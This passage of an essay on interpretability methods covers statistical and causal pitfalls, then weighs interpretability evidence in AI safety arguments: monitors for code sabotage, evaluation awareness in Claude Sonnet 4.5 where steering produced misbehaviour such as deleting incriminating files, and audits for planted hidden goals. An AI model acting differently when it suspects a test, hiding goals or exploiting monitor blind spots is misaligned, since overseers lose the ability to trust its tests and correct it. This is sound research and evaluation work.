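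The usual significance test gives a false positive for about 5% of the components that have nothing to do with sentiment. Someone who checks 50 components in each of 12 layers runs 600 tests. If there is nothing to find, about 30 results (600 × 0.05) will still look significant, and a paper that shows only the best five will look convincing. Even with 14 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 51% (1 − 0.95¹⁴).

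The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/600, or about 0.00008. With 300 sentences, a correlation must reach about 0.11 to pass the ordinary threshold and about twice that to pass the corrected one. The researchers left out the correction to show what an uncorrected analysis produces, and they did not expect their weak correlations to pass the corrected threshold.

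Researchers can correct for the number of tests they ran only if they know how many there were. Elman did not say how many pairs of components he had looked at before choosing the first and the eleventh. Someone who browses an SAE's latents until one looks interesting is also running tests, usually without counting them.

### A better baseline than chance

As with SAEs, a probe can succeed on a random network because random weights leave much of the information in the text intact, and no correction changes this. "Terrible" still produces a different pattern from "wonderful", so the probe only has to learn which patterns go with bad reviews.

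Suppose a probe is right 80% of the time on a trained network, the same kind of probe is right 76% of the time on random networks, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. Only the 4-point difference between the trained and random networks is evidence of anything the network learned. The 30-point difference from chance also reflects information that was already in the text.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* made this comparison for a trained BERT and 100 copies with random weights, using 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained model predicted sentiment much better than guessing. None did significantly better than the probes on the random copies, although the later layers showed an upward trend. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random copies only in the middle layers. The other layers still contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes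 from the words themselves and remains after they pass through random layers.

If *b* of the *B* random copies do at least as well as the trained network, the test's *p*-value is (1 + *b*)/(1 + *B*). If none does, 20 copies are enough for a *p*-value below 5%, since 1/21 is about 4.8%.

A null model has to match the question. In a third experiment, the researchers trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a small Pythia language model's activations for their names. This time they kept the model's learned word vectors and randomised only the layers that process them, to measure what those layers add. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Passing them through all the random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, clearly so by the end of the model. The trained layers therefore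 do add to the model's representation of geography, but a comparison with guessing would have greatly exaggerated how much.

Null models reveal when a method finds something that isn't there. Researchers can also check whether a method finds what is there by using it on a system that people already understand. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied popular methods of analysing brain data to a classical microprocessor. Engineers understand such a chip at every level, and researchers can do any experiment they like on it, so they can judge whether a method's account of the chip is right, which nobody can yet do for a brain. Goodfire took the same approach when it replicated the year-comparison mechanism in GPT-2, which other researchers had already traced.

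### Many circuits for one behaviour

An explanation can pass all of these tests and still have rivals that pass them too. In a network where units A and B both copy a single input, and the output comes on if either unit is on, "A carries the signal" and "B carries the signal" both predict every output correctly. The two explanations are also equally simple, so simplicity can't decide between them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses this example to show how better experiments can. Turning A on while the input is off makes the output come on, which contradicts the explanation that mentions only B. Doing the same with B contradicts the explanation that mentions only A, so the explanation has to include both. These experiments depend on knowing which units to test, and nobody knows that in a large network.

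In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed exclusive-or. They tested every circuit, a set of units and connections linking the inputs to the output, by deleting the rest of the network. Eighty-five circuits still computed exclusive-or perfectly.

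They then tried to interpret each circuit by matching its units to logic gates, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. One unit can have two labels. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are off, 0.5 when one is on and 1 when both are on. If we count anything above 0.25 as "on", the unit computes "or", but if we raise the threshold to 0.75, it computes "and". The activations give us no reason to prefer either threshold.

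Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that could implement them. They judged each match by patching and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. So even the stricter test, which checks what happens inside the network, did not show which algorithm the network used.

Some of these counts overstate the disagreement. For example, a working circuit with one superfluous connection is counted as a separate circuit. But choosing only the simplest or sparsest candidates still left more than one. The ambiguity also grew with the width of the hidden layers, as the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 with two units per layer to 910,000 with five.

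We don't know whether large models are equally ambiguous. They might be less so, because networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer interpretations, up to about four gates, and a language model computes many things. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Those layers were only three units wide, so this is a small step towards realistic sizes.

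### When a patch misleads

Interventions such as patching are better evidence than a cluster tree or a probe, but they can mislead in their own way.

The best-known example involves a task called indirect object identification. Given "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to", a model should continue with "Anna". In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 does this. It relies mainly on attention heads, the separate attention mechanisms within a layer. Some heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to ignore the repeated name and copy the other one.

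Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, searched for the direction that carries the first-or-second signal. They used an automatic method to find the direction that most effectively changes the model's answer when patched. They worried that such a search might find a direction that works only because of the patching, and a network with three hidden units shows how this can happen.

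| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight to the output | 0 | 2 | 1 | |
| Activations for input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Activations for input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, after patching from input 5 along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The network copies its input to its output through unit 3. Unit 1 varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while unit 2 could affect the output but is always 0. When the input is 1, units 1 and 2 are therefore 1 and 0. Patching in the value from an input of 5 along the direction halfway between these two units changes their sum to 5 and leaves their difference at 1, so they become 3 and 2. The output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3, which is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. A researcher would conclude that this direction carries the input to the output, although normally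 only unit 3 does.

Makelov and colleagues looked for such a direction in GPT-2 among the neurons of layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had not found to matter for this task. They also looked in the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds its output to and later layers read from. They took each patch from the same sentence with the names in the opposite order, to try to make the model give the wrong name. In the table, a loss of more than 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

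| What they patched | Loss of preference for the right name | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Direction among layer 8's neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All of layer 8's neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the main name-copying heads cannot read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
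| The whole residual stream at that point | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The direction in the residual stream passes every comparison. The direction among layer 8's neurons loses most of its effect when the part that cannot influence anything is removed, and patching the whole layer even makes the model slightly more confident of the right name. In the most informative control, the researchers replaced the layer's weights with random numbers and still found a direction, which had a stronger effect than the original.

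Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They regard such directions as facts about how networks represent things, and note that the test also rejects unit 3 in the toy network, which everyone agrees is genuine. By their calculation, removing the part of unit 3's direction that cannot affect the output leaves only a fifth of its effect. They get that result because they don't rescale the shortened direction to its normal length of 1. With rescaling, unit 3 keeps its full effect, but so does the misleading direction, so the test cannot tell the two apart in this network with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues had already warned that the distinction is artificial in such a small example.

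The two groups also disagree about GPT-2. Wu and colleagues consider changing 4.2% of answers a failure to find anything, and report figures around 85% in their own work on another model. Makelov and colleagues reply in effect that several components usually contribute to the same behavior, so intervening on one matters if it removes nearly half of the model's preference, even if that alone rarely changes the answer. The result with random weights seems more important than the size of the effect. If the search succeeds in a layer that has learned nothing, its success in a trained layer is weak evidence that the layer carries the signal.

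The same problem may explain an earlier finding that editing a layer's weights can change a fact even when the layer does not seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues made a larger version of GPT-2 complete a sentence about the Eiffel Tower with "Rome" by patching one direction. They showed that a popular way of editing facts, which makes a small change to one layer's weights, is nearly equivalent to such a patch. A successful edit therefore shows that changing a layer can change the answer, but it does not show where the model normally looks the answer up.

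### Maps that can fit anything

Causal abstraction turns the patching test into a formal definition. A researcher proposes an algorithm with named variables, such as "which name came first", and a map from each variable to the part of the activations that holds it. The algorithm counts as a description of the network if patching those parts always changes the output as the algorithm predicts. In practice researchers nearly always use linear maps, but the definition does not require them.

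*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that without this restriction the test is uninformative, because any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that solves it. The proof mainly assumes that every layer keeps different inputs distinguishable, and that every possible output can be produced by some activation vector in each layer. Both assumptions are plausible for language models, at least approximately. Given such a network, a complicated enough map can do the computing itself, using the network as little more than an encoding of the input. It recovers the input from the activations, works out what the algorithm would do, and picks activations that produce that answer.

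The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. They used Pythia models and the indirect-object task, with an algorithm whose one internal variable records the order of the names. With a non-linear map, the patches gave the predicted answer 100% of the time in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With a linear map, the match improved roughly as the model learned the task. The researchers felt that this favoured the linear representation hypothesis but could not formally justify this view.

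The non-linear map failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in its training. Testing on new kinds of input is therefore a practical defence, though it gives no guarantee. Requiring linear maps is another defence, but it assumes that the network represents the variable linearly. If the network stores the variable in some other form, a linear map may miss it.

In 2019, Hewitt and Liang used random labels to expose the same trade-off in probes. Sutter and colleagues say that they are reviving that debate and that the literature on probes never settled it. It has come up again with the verbalizers of 2026. The errors return largely because researchers adopt new methods that can express explanations the old ones could not, and that extra freedom also lets the new methods fit more false explanations. The old control can't be applied until someone works out what "random labels"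 would mean for an alignment map or a translator, and by then the first results have usually been published.

### Unwritten assumptions

Controls would carry over more easily if papers stated the assumptions their conclusions depend on. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that papers rarely do this. The 2023 account of the indirect-object circuit relied on the assumption that patching does not activate pathways that are normally unused, and Makelov and colleagues later showed that it can. Work on SAEs relied on the assumption that the dictionary is the model's own set of features, and Leask and colleagues later tested this and found evidence against it. In economics, by contrast, researchers who claim to have found a cause are expected to state at the outset which assumptions the claim needs.

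Lin and Liu looked for statements of assumptions in 30 interpretability papers and found none with a section dedicated to them. They chose the papers deliberately, so we cannot tell from the sample how common the omission is. Their two coders also worked only from titles, abstracts and details such as the venue. Abstracts seldom mention a section on assumptions, so the count would probably have been close to zero whatever the papers contained.

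A smaller audit of ten papers is better evidence because it included the main text, although only one person did the coding. None of the ten had a section dedicated to assumptions, but six discussed their assumptions in part. The coder found no explicit statement of assumptions in the other four. That seems harsh for one of them, in which Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are really made of features.

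Lin and Liu also report that many papers support a causal claim with a good score on some measure, without explaining why the score would identify the cause. They found this in 19 to 26 of the 30 papers, depending on how they settled disagreements between coders. The exact number means little, but high label scores for SAEs have been used in the same way. Lin and Liu propose that authors list their assumptions, test at least one, and say how the conclusion would change if it failed. They concede that this could become a routine paragraph that readers ignore.

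### Does an explanation have to be the only one?

Many philosophers of science would accept several explanations of the same behaviour. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, which has a Lagrangian and a Hamiltonian form. The two describe the world in different terms and make identical predictions, and physicists use whichever is convenient. On this pragmatic view, an explanation of a network is good if it helps people predict or control the network.

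Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that training builds structure into a network, that this structure amounts to an explanation of its behaviour, and that researchers can extract it. They call an explanation faithful only if its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer, so getting the outputs right is not enough. This standard would rule out many rival explanations. But researchers have to translate an explanation in human terms into activations before they can compare the two, and Sutter and colleagues showed how much the result depends on which translations are allowed. Even someone who believes there is a single true explanation still needs evidence that distinguishes it from its rivals.

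How much rival descriptions matter depends on what someone wants to do. Anthropic's researchers used descriptions of Claude's activations to find the half-translated examples in its training data. Those examples confirmed the researchers' suspicion independently, so it no longer mattered whether another description of the activations would have been equally good.

In the network with units A and B, the explanation "A carries the signal" is good enough for predicting the output, since every rival explanation makes the same predictions. But it is useless to someone who wants to switch the behaviour off by removing A, because B will keep it going. Researchers have found that language models can compensate in a similar way when a component that seemed essential is ablated. A useful explanation is therefore enough when its rivals make the same predictions for the inputs and changes that someone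 cares about, or when a separate check can confirm the result. Otherwise the researcher has to look for rivals, in this case by removing A and seeing whether the output still comes on.

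## How much weight can an interpretability finding bear in a safety argument?

The cases that matter most in a safety argument are usually ones nobody has tested, such as requests from next month's users or a model that has found a way to cheat without being caught. The argument therefore has to extrapolate from the cases researchers tested, and some conclusions require much more extrapolation than others.

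### From a finding to a conclusion

Suppose a company wants a model to write code without a person checking every line. The company has a probe whose reading goes up when the model sabotages code in tests. To conclude that the arrangement is safe, the company needs all of the following to be true:

1. The probe distinguishes sabotage from honest work in new tests as well as in the examples used to train it.
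2. It responds to the sabotage and not to a shortcut, such as the artificial style of the test files.
3. It also works when the model sabotages code in real use, even if the model is trying to avoid detection.
4. The company runs the probe everywhere the model works.
5. Someone acts on an alarm before the damage is done.

If these five claims each have an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 59% (0.9⁵). Interpretability research can help with the first three, but the last two depend on how the company operates.

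monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test such claims separately. One claim is that monitors cover every internal use of the company's models. Another is that the monitors would detect an agent that had gone rogue. A company can support the claim about coverage with its own records, but to support the claim about detection it needs staged attacks or real incidents.

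The table ranks some common claims by how much evidence they need, starting with the least.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This direction changes the model's behaviour | An intervention that has more effect than equally strong changes in other directions |
| This monitor catches some cases | A few real or realistic cases that it caught, and a tolerable number of false alarms |
| This direction represents the model's suspicion that it is being tested | Experiments that rule out other meanings of the direction |
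| This monitor catches 95% of cases | A large, representative sample of cases where the right answer is known |
| The model has no hidden goal | A search that covers every kind of hidden goal and has a known, high chance of finding each |

One good experiment can establish that a direction changes behaviour. A monitor can be useful even if nobody is sure what it detects, as long as future cases resemble the ones it has caught. The claim that a model has no hidden goal is the hardest to support because the evidence for it is a search that found nothing, and the search may have been inadequate. We need to know the search's sensitivity (its chance of finding a goal that is there) and its coverage (the kinds of goal and the situations it includes). A sparse autoencoder latent for words starting with S did not activate on "short", so even a latent with an accurate label can have an unexpected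 gap.

### Three hundred clean audits

A short calculation shows how much an unsuccessful search can prove. Suppose a fault occurs in a fraction *p* of a model's episodes, where an episode is one conversation or task, and an audit of a faulty episode detects the fault with probability *s*. Each audit of a random episode then has a probability *ps* of finding the fault. The probability that 300 independent audits all find nothing is

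(1 − *ps*)³⁰⁰.

The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this probability 5%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one detection more than 95% of the time. Solving for *ps* gives 0.00994, or about 1%.

The bound is therefore about 1% for a perfect detector (*s* = 1), about 2% for one that catches half of the faults, and about 10% for one that catches a tenth. If the detector never catches the fault, 300 clean audits provide no evidence.

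Even 1% is a high rate for a serious fault. A model that handles a million episodes a day could have the fault in 10,000 of them and still be within the bound. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, a company would need about 30,000 clean audits with a perfect detector, or 60,000 with one that catches half of the faults.

The calculation also assumes that the audited episodes are a random sample of real use. If the model detects audits and behaves well in them, the result applies only to audits. A hidden goal is also a property of the whole model, so 300 audits of one model are not 300 independent chances to find it. A method that cannot detect a certain kind of goal will miss it every time, so finding that goal requires a different method.

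### Alarms about rare faults

A monitor that runs during real use avoids the sampling problem, but when faults are rare, nearly all of its alarms are false. Take a monitor that catches 95% of faulty episodes and gives a false alarm on 1% of the others. If one episode in 10,000 is faulty, a million episodes will on average produce these results:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty episodes | 95 | 5 | 100 |
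| Other episodes | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are correct, or about 1%. The monitor is still useful because the roughly 1% of episodes it flags contain most of the faults, but someone has to review the alarms. Suppose a second monitor with the same error rates checks every flagged episode, and its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's. About 90 correct alarms and 100 false ones remain, so nearly half are correct, but the number of missed faults rises from 5 to about 10. If both monitors tend to make the same mistakes, the second one helps much less.

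OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system of this kind for the company's internal use of its models. Activation probes come first, followed by a model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally people. An interpretability tool in the first layer only has to pick out episodes worth a closer look. Later layers can correct its false alarms but can't recover cases it misses.

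OpenAI tests its system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current traffic. Such tests are essential because the calculations above depend on error rates that researchers often do not know. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness is poorly understood.

### When misbehaviour fell to zero

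Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers tested the model on 100 artificial scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour, such as deleting files that incriminated the model. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, had misbehaved in about 11% of them. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none, but more than 80% of the time it wrote that the situation looked like a test. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published with the model, describes how the researchers investigated whether this suspicion caused the good behaviour.

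They picked fourteen directions in activation space that might represent the suspicion. Ten were SAE latents, including one labelled "fake or suspicious content" that had become more active on such scenarios during training. The other four came from pairs of prompts. One, for example, was the model's activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" minus those for "The following is a real scenario". They then ran the scenarios again while pushing the activations away from one direction at a time, a technique called steering.

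Steering against any of the fourteen directions made the model mention tests less often. For some directions, it also led to misbehaviour, in at most 8–9% of scenarios. Most of the other directions led to misbehaviour in 1–5% of scenarios or in none. As a control, steering along ten random SAE latents reduced mentions of tests by less and caused no misbehaviour.

They repeated the experiment on two other sets of scenarios:

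| Scenarios | How often Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test | Misbehaviour without steering | Highest misbehaviour with steering | Misbehaviour of Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial temptations (100) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Sabotage of research (50) | 100% | 0% | A few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not reported |

The 8% rate of misbehaviour, which people often cite as the model's true rate, comes from an altered model in one set of scenarios. It is also imprecise, because eight bad outcomes in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%. As the highest of fourteen results, it is likely to be partly luck.

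Anthropic's main explanation is that the suspicion helped to restrain the model. This would not require a plan to deceive anyone, since noticing a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles. But several other explanations could account for some or all of the change:

- The directions might combine suspicion with a tendency to behave well, so that steering weakened both. Anthropic couldn't rule this out but considered it less likely, because the contrasting prompts did not mention good or bad behaviour.
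- Steering might have impaired the model's reasoning. In one scenario the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should, which was unusual even for a model that misbehaves. The random latents are a control for this, but the researchers matched their strength only to the other SAE latents and not to the four directions from pairs of prompts.
- Steering might have made the model less wary in general. In longer audits, the extra misbehaviour mostly took the form of going along with harmful instructions, and not of pursuing harmful goals unprompted. A model that no longer notices "suspicious content" might do this whatever it makes of tests.

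The researchers also looked for signs that the latents matter without steering. They ran an earlier version of the model on the scenarios 1,000 times and tried to predict from four latents which runs would go wrong. The predictions were better than chance but weak, so these latents explain only a small part of the model's normal variation in behaviour.

Commenters on *LessWrong*, an online forum, disagreed about what the zero meant. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card and Alignment*, one argued that suspicion could not be the main reason for the good results, because some of the tests looked just like real use. Another replied that this was weak evidence, because a scheming model would misbehave only very rarely. The calculation with 300 audits supports the reply, because even a large set of perfectly realistic tests will probably miss a very rare fault.

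The next comparable experiment had a different outcome. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that when Anthropic steered Claude Opus 4.5 in a similar way, the model mentioned tests less often but misbehaved hardly any more than before. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios that resembled the tests, but had stopped doing so for Opus 4.5. Hua guesses, without much confidence, that Opus 4.5 relied less on the thought of a test as a reminder to behave.

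Steering may also have stopped Opus 4.5 from mentioning its suspicion without removing it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. It used a model built to output a marker depending on whether it takes a prompt for a test. Stating in the prompt that the situation was not a test brought the marker's frequency close to zero, while steering was less effective. If some suspicion also remained in Sonnet 4.5, the 8% figure could be too low.

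The experiment is strong evidence that certain directions affect Sonnet 4.5's behaviour in these scenarios. It is weaker evidence that they do so by removing the model's suspicion that it is being tested, and it can't be used to estimate how often the model misbehaves in real use. But it showed that the score of zero shouldn't be taken at face value, which was useful to know before the release.

### Searching for a planted goal

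Anthropic's researchers knew what they were looking for in Sonnet 4.5. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether people could find a hidden goal without knowing what it was. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the networks that grade a model's answers during training, and then trained it to conceal this goal. Four teams looked for problems in the model without knowing how it had been trained.

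Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the goal. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, adds that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, divides auditing methods into searching the training data, interacting with the model, and examining its weights or activations. The successful teams could do all three, whereas the fourth could only interact with the model. The game therefore shows that a well-equipped team can find a planted goal, but not how much interpretability contributed.

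Three successes in four attempts do not give a reliable estimate of sensitivity. They are compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 19% to 99%, and all four teams studied the same model.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built a much larger test. They trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. An AI agent, rather than a human team, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the investigation succeeded if any of them was right.

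With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool, which used a helper model to write many fragments of text for the model under investigation to complete, raised this to 58.0%. The interpretability tools raised the average success rate on the easiest group of models from 40.2% to 46.9%. Among models trained on conversations, they made little difference when the training against confessing was weaker and made the results slightly worse when it was stronger.

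The agent often failed to use good evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing code to fit the tests. For this model, the SAE surfaced latents for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. Another tool steered models towards honesty, which lowered the success rate to 22.3%. The steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating those faults.

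Planted behaviours are probably easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that they trained each behaviour into the model explicitly, and that narrow training of this kind leaves a small, readable trace in the activations. A goal that developed gradually during ordinary training might be spread more widely. The agent also knew there was something to find. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often an auditor would wrongly report one in a model that has none.

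Planted behaviours may put interpretability at a disadvantage in one respect. A commenter on an essay by Neel Nanda noted that companies train their products to seem friendly and harmless much more thoroughly than researchers train test models. Conversation might therefore reveal less about a real product than about a test model, and the product's activations might be more informative by comparison. Nobody can check this directly without examples of natural hidden goals.

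The results also show how little a clean audit proves when sensitivity is low. Averaged over all the tools, success rates ranged from 51.3% for the easiest group of models to 22.2% for the hardest. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and an audit that never gives false alarms finds nothing:

| Sensitivity of the audit | Chance of a hidden goal after a clean audit |
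|---|---|
| 22% | 8.0% |
| 51% | 5.2% |
| 95% | 0.6% |

The agent in this test used Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so stronger investigators would presumably do better. But anyone who uses a figure from the last row has to show that the audit would find 95% of natural hidden goals.

### A guarantee or one more layer

Amodei was optimistic in 2025 that interpretability would become that reliable. He compared the ideal tool to an MRI scan that could reveal a wide range of problems, including deception and power-seeking, and he expected such scans to become a key part of how companies test their most capable models. Anthropic's goal was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, but Amodei himself would "bet strongly" on a reliable scan within five to ten years, and he worried that very powerful AI might arrive sooner.

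Nanda replied the following month in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He had once believed that interpretability was the only realistic way to be sure of a very capable model, because a model can fake its behaviour more easily than its thoughts. He now considered this an "isolated demand for rigor" because it applied a high standard to behavioural tests but overlooked problems with interpretability, such as superposition and the errors in its best tools. He didn't expect either approach to provide highly reliable safeguards against an AI far more intelligent than people, though he acknowledged that research by AI systems might change this.

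Nanda and Amodei disagree less than the title of Nanda's essay suggests. Nanda used "high reliability" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. A tool that found 80% of a model's problems would meet Anthropic's goal but fall far short of that standard. Nanda also acknowledged that Amodei had not explicitly called interpretability the only reliable path.

Nanda still wants interpretability as one of several safeguards, because its errors may differ from those of other methods. In the example with two monitors, the second was so useful only because its errors were independent of the first's. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective.

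Nanda also argued that it would be extremely hard to prove that a model contains no deception, and asked whether people would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of it. A commenter suggested avoiding the problem by running only the part people understand. If 99.9% of the model were enough to do useful work, leaving out the other 0.1% would remove any deception in it.

Running only the parts of a model that we understand could in principle exclude deception, but whether it does depends on what counts as understanding. One respondent estimated that existing explanations account for about 20% to 50% of the tiny parts of a model they address. A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction might also carry unexplained information in the exact values of its latents, so running the "understood" part could reproduce the deception.

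So far, the evidence fits Nanda's view better. Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that it had become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations, which suggests that reliable detection of most problems was still some way off. Amodei's longer forecast could still prove right, since its deadline is between 2030 and 2035.

### What developers did with the evidence in 2026

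After the Sonnet 4.5 audit, Anthropic recommended that examining a model's internals become a standard part of testing before release. Its 2026 system cards still used this evidence, mainly to judge how far to trust the behavioural tests. The Claude Sonnet 5 card states that the model's internal representations seem largely able to distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic added that this had so far shown only modest effects on behaviour.

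cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examined the corresponding evidence for Claude Mythos 5.2. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of the model's audits, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 on whether the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect an important choice. Of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, 43% scored 6 or higher, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models.

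cheema objects that the system card hardly addresses how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. This is a serious omission for a safety argument. If the model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, the 43% hardly matters. If suspicion makes it behave much better, the good results in those transcripts tell us little about real use. Steering experiments like those on Sonnet 4.5 could help to distinguish the two, despite their faults.

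Developers combine this evidence with other evidence when they judge a model's overall risk. Anthropic does so under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it requires as models become more capable. In June 2026, Anthropic described the alignment risk of Claude Mythos 5 as "very low" (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published that September, raised the assessment to "low" because uncertainty had grown after the company disclosed incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

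Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed that the risk was still low in November, but called such assessments "a function of vibes". He meant that the company collects a great deal of data and then makes a judgement without stating a rule that connects the two. The criticism is fair for interpretability. A system card can report that 43% of transcripts showed signs of suspicion without stating what percentage would have changed the conclusion. Choosing that threshold in advance would show how much weight the finding carries.

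### Six checks and what they cost

The table lists checks for using an interpretability finding in a safety argument. Each check would have exposed a mistake that researchers or their readers made.

| Check | Mistake it would have exposed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the analysis on networks with random weights | Researchers credited training with clusters that Kolen later found in untrained networks | About 20 repeats for a basic significance test, each with its own dictionary if the method is an SAE |
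| Test the label on a different collection of inputs | BERT's neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about songs, but only in one collection of text | Finding or creating the second collection, and giving up labels that fail |
| Change the activation, and compare the effect with equally strong changes in other directions | A probe read verb tense from a network that had no use for it | Extra runs of the model, and a risk of putting it in a state it never reaches by itself |
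| Record how many patterns you examined before choosing one | Elman showed the first and eleventh components without explaining the choice | A stricter threshold, which hides some weak but real effects |
| Count misses and false alarms on cases where you know the answer, including harmless ones | The latent for words starting with S missed "short" | Building the cases; Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models and ran about 11,600 investigations, without any harmless models |
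| State which models and situations the evidence covers | Readers applied the 1969 theorems about limited perceptrons to neural networks of every kind | A narrower conclusion, which may not be enough to justify releasing the model |
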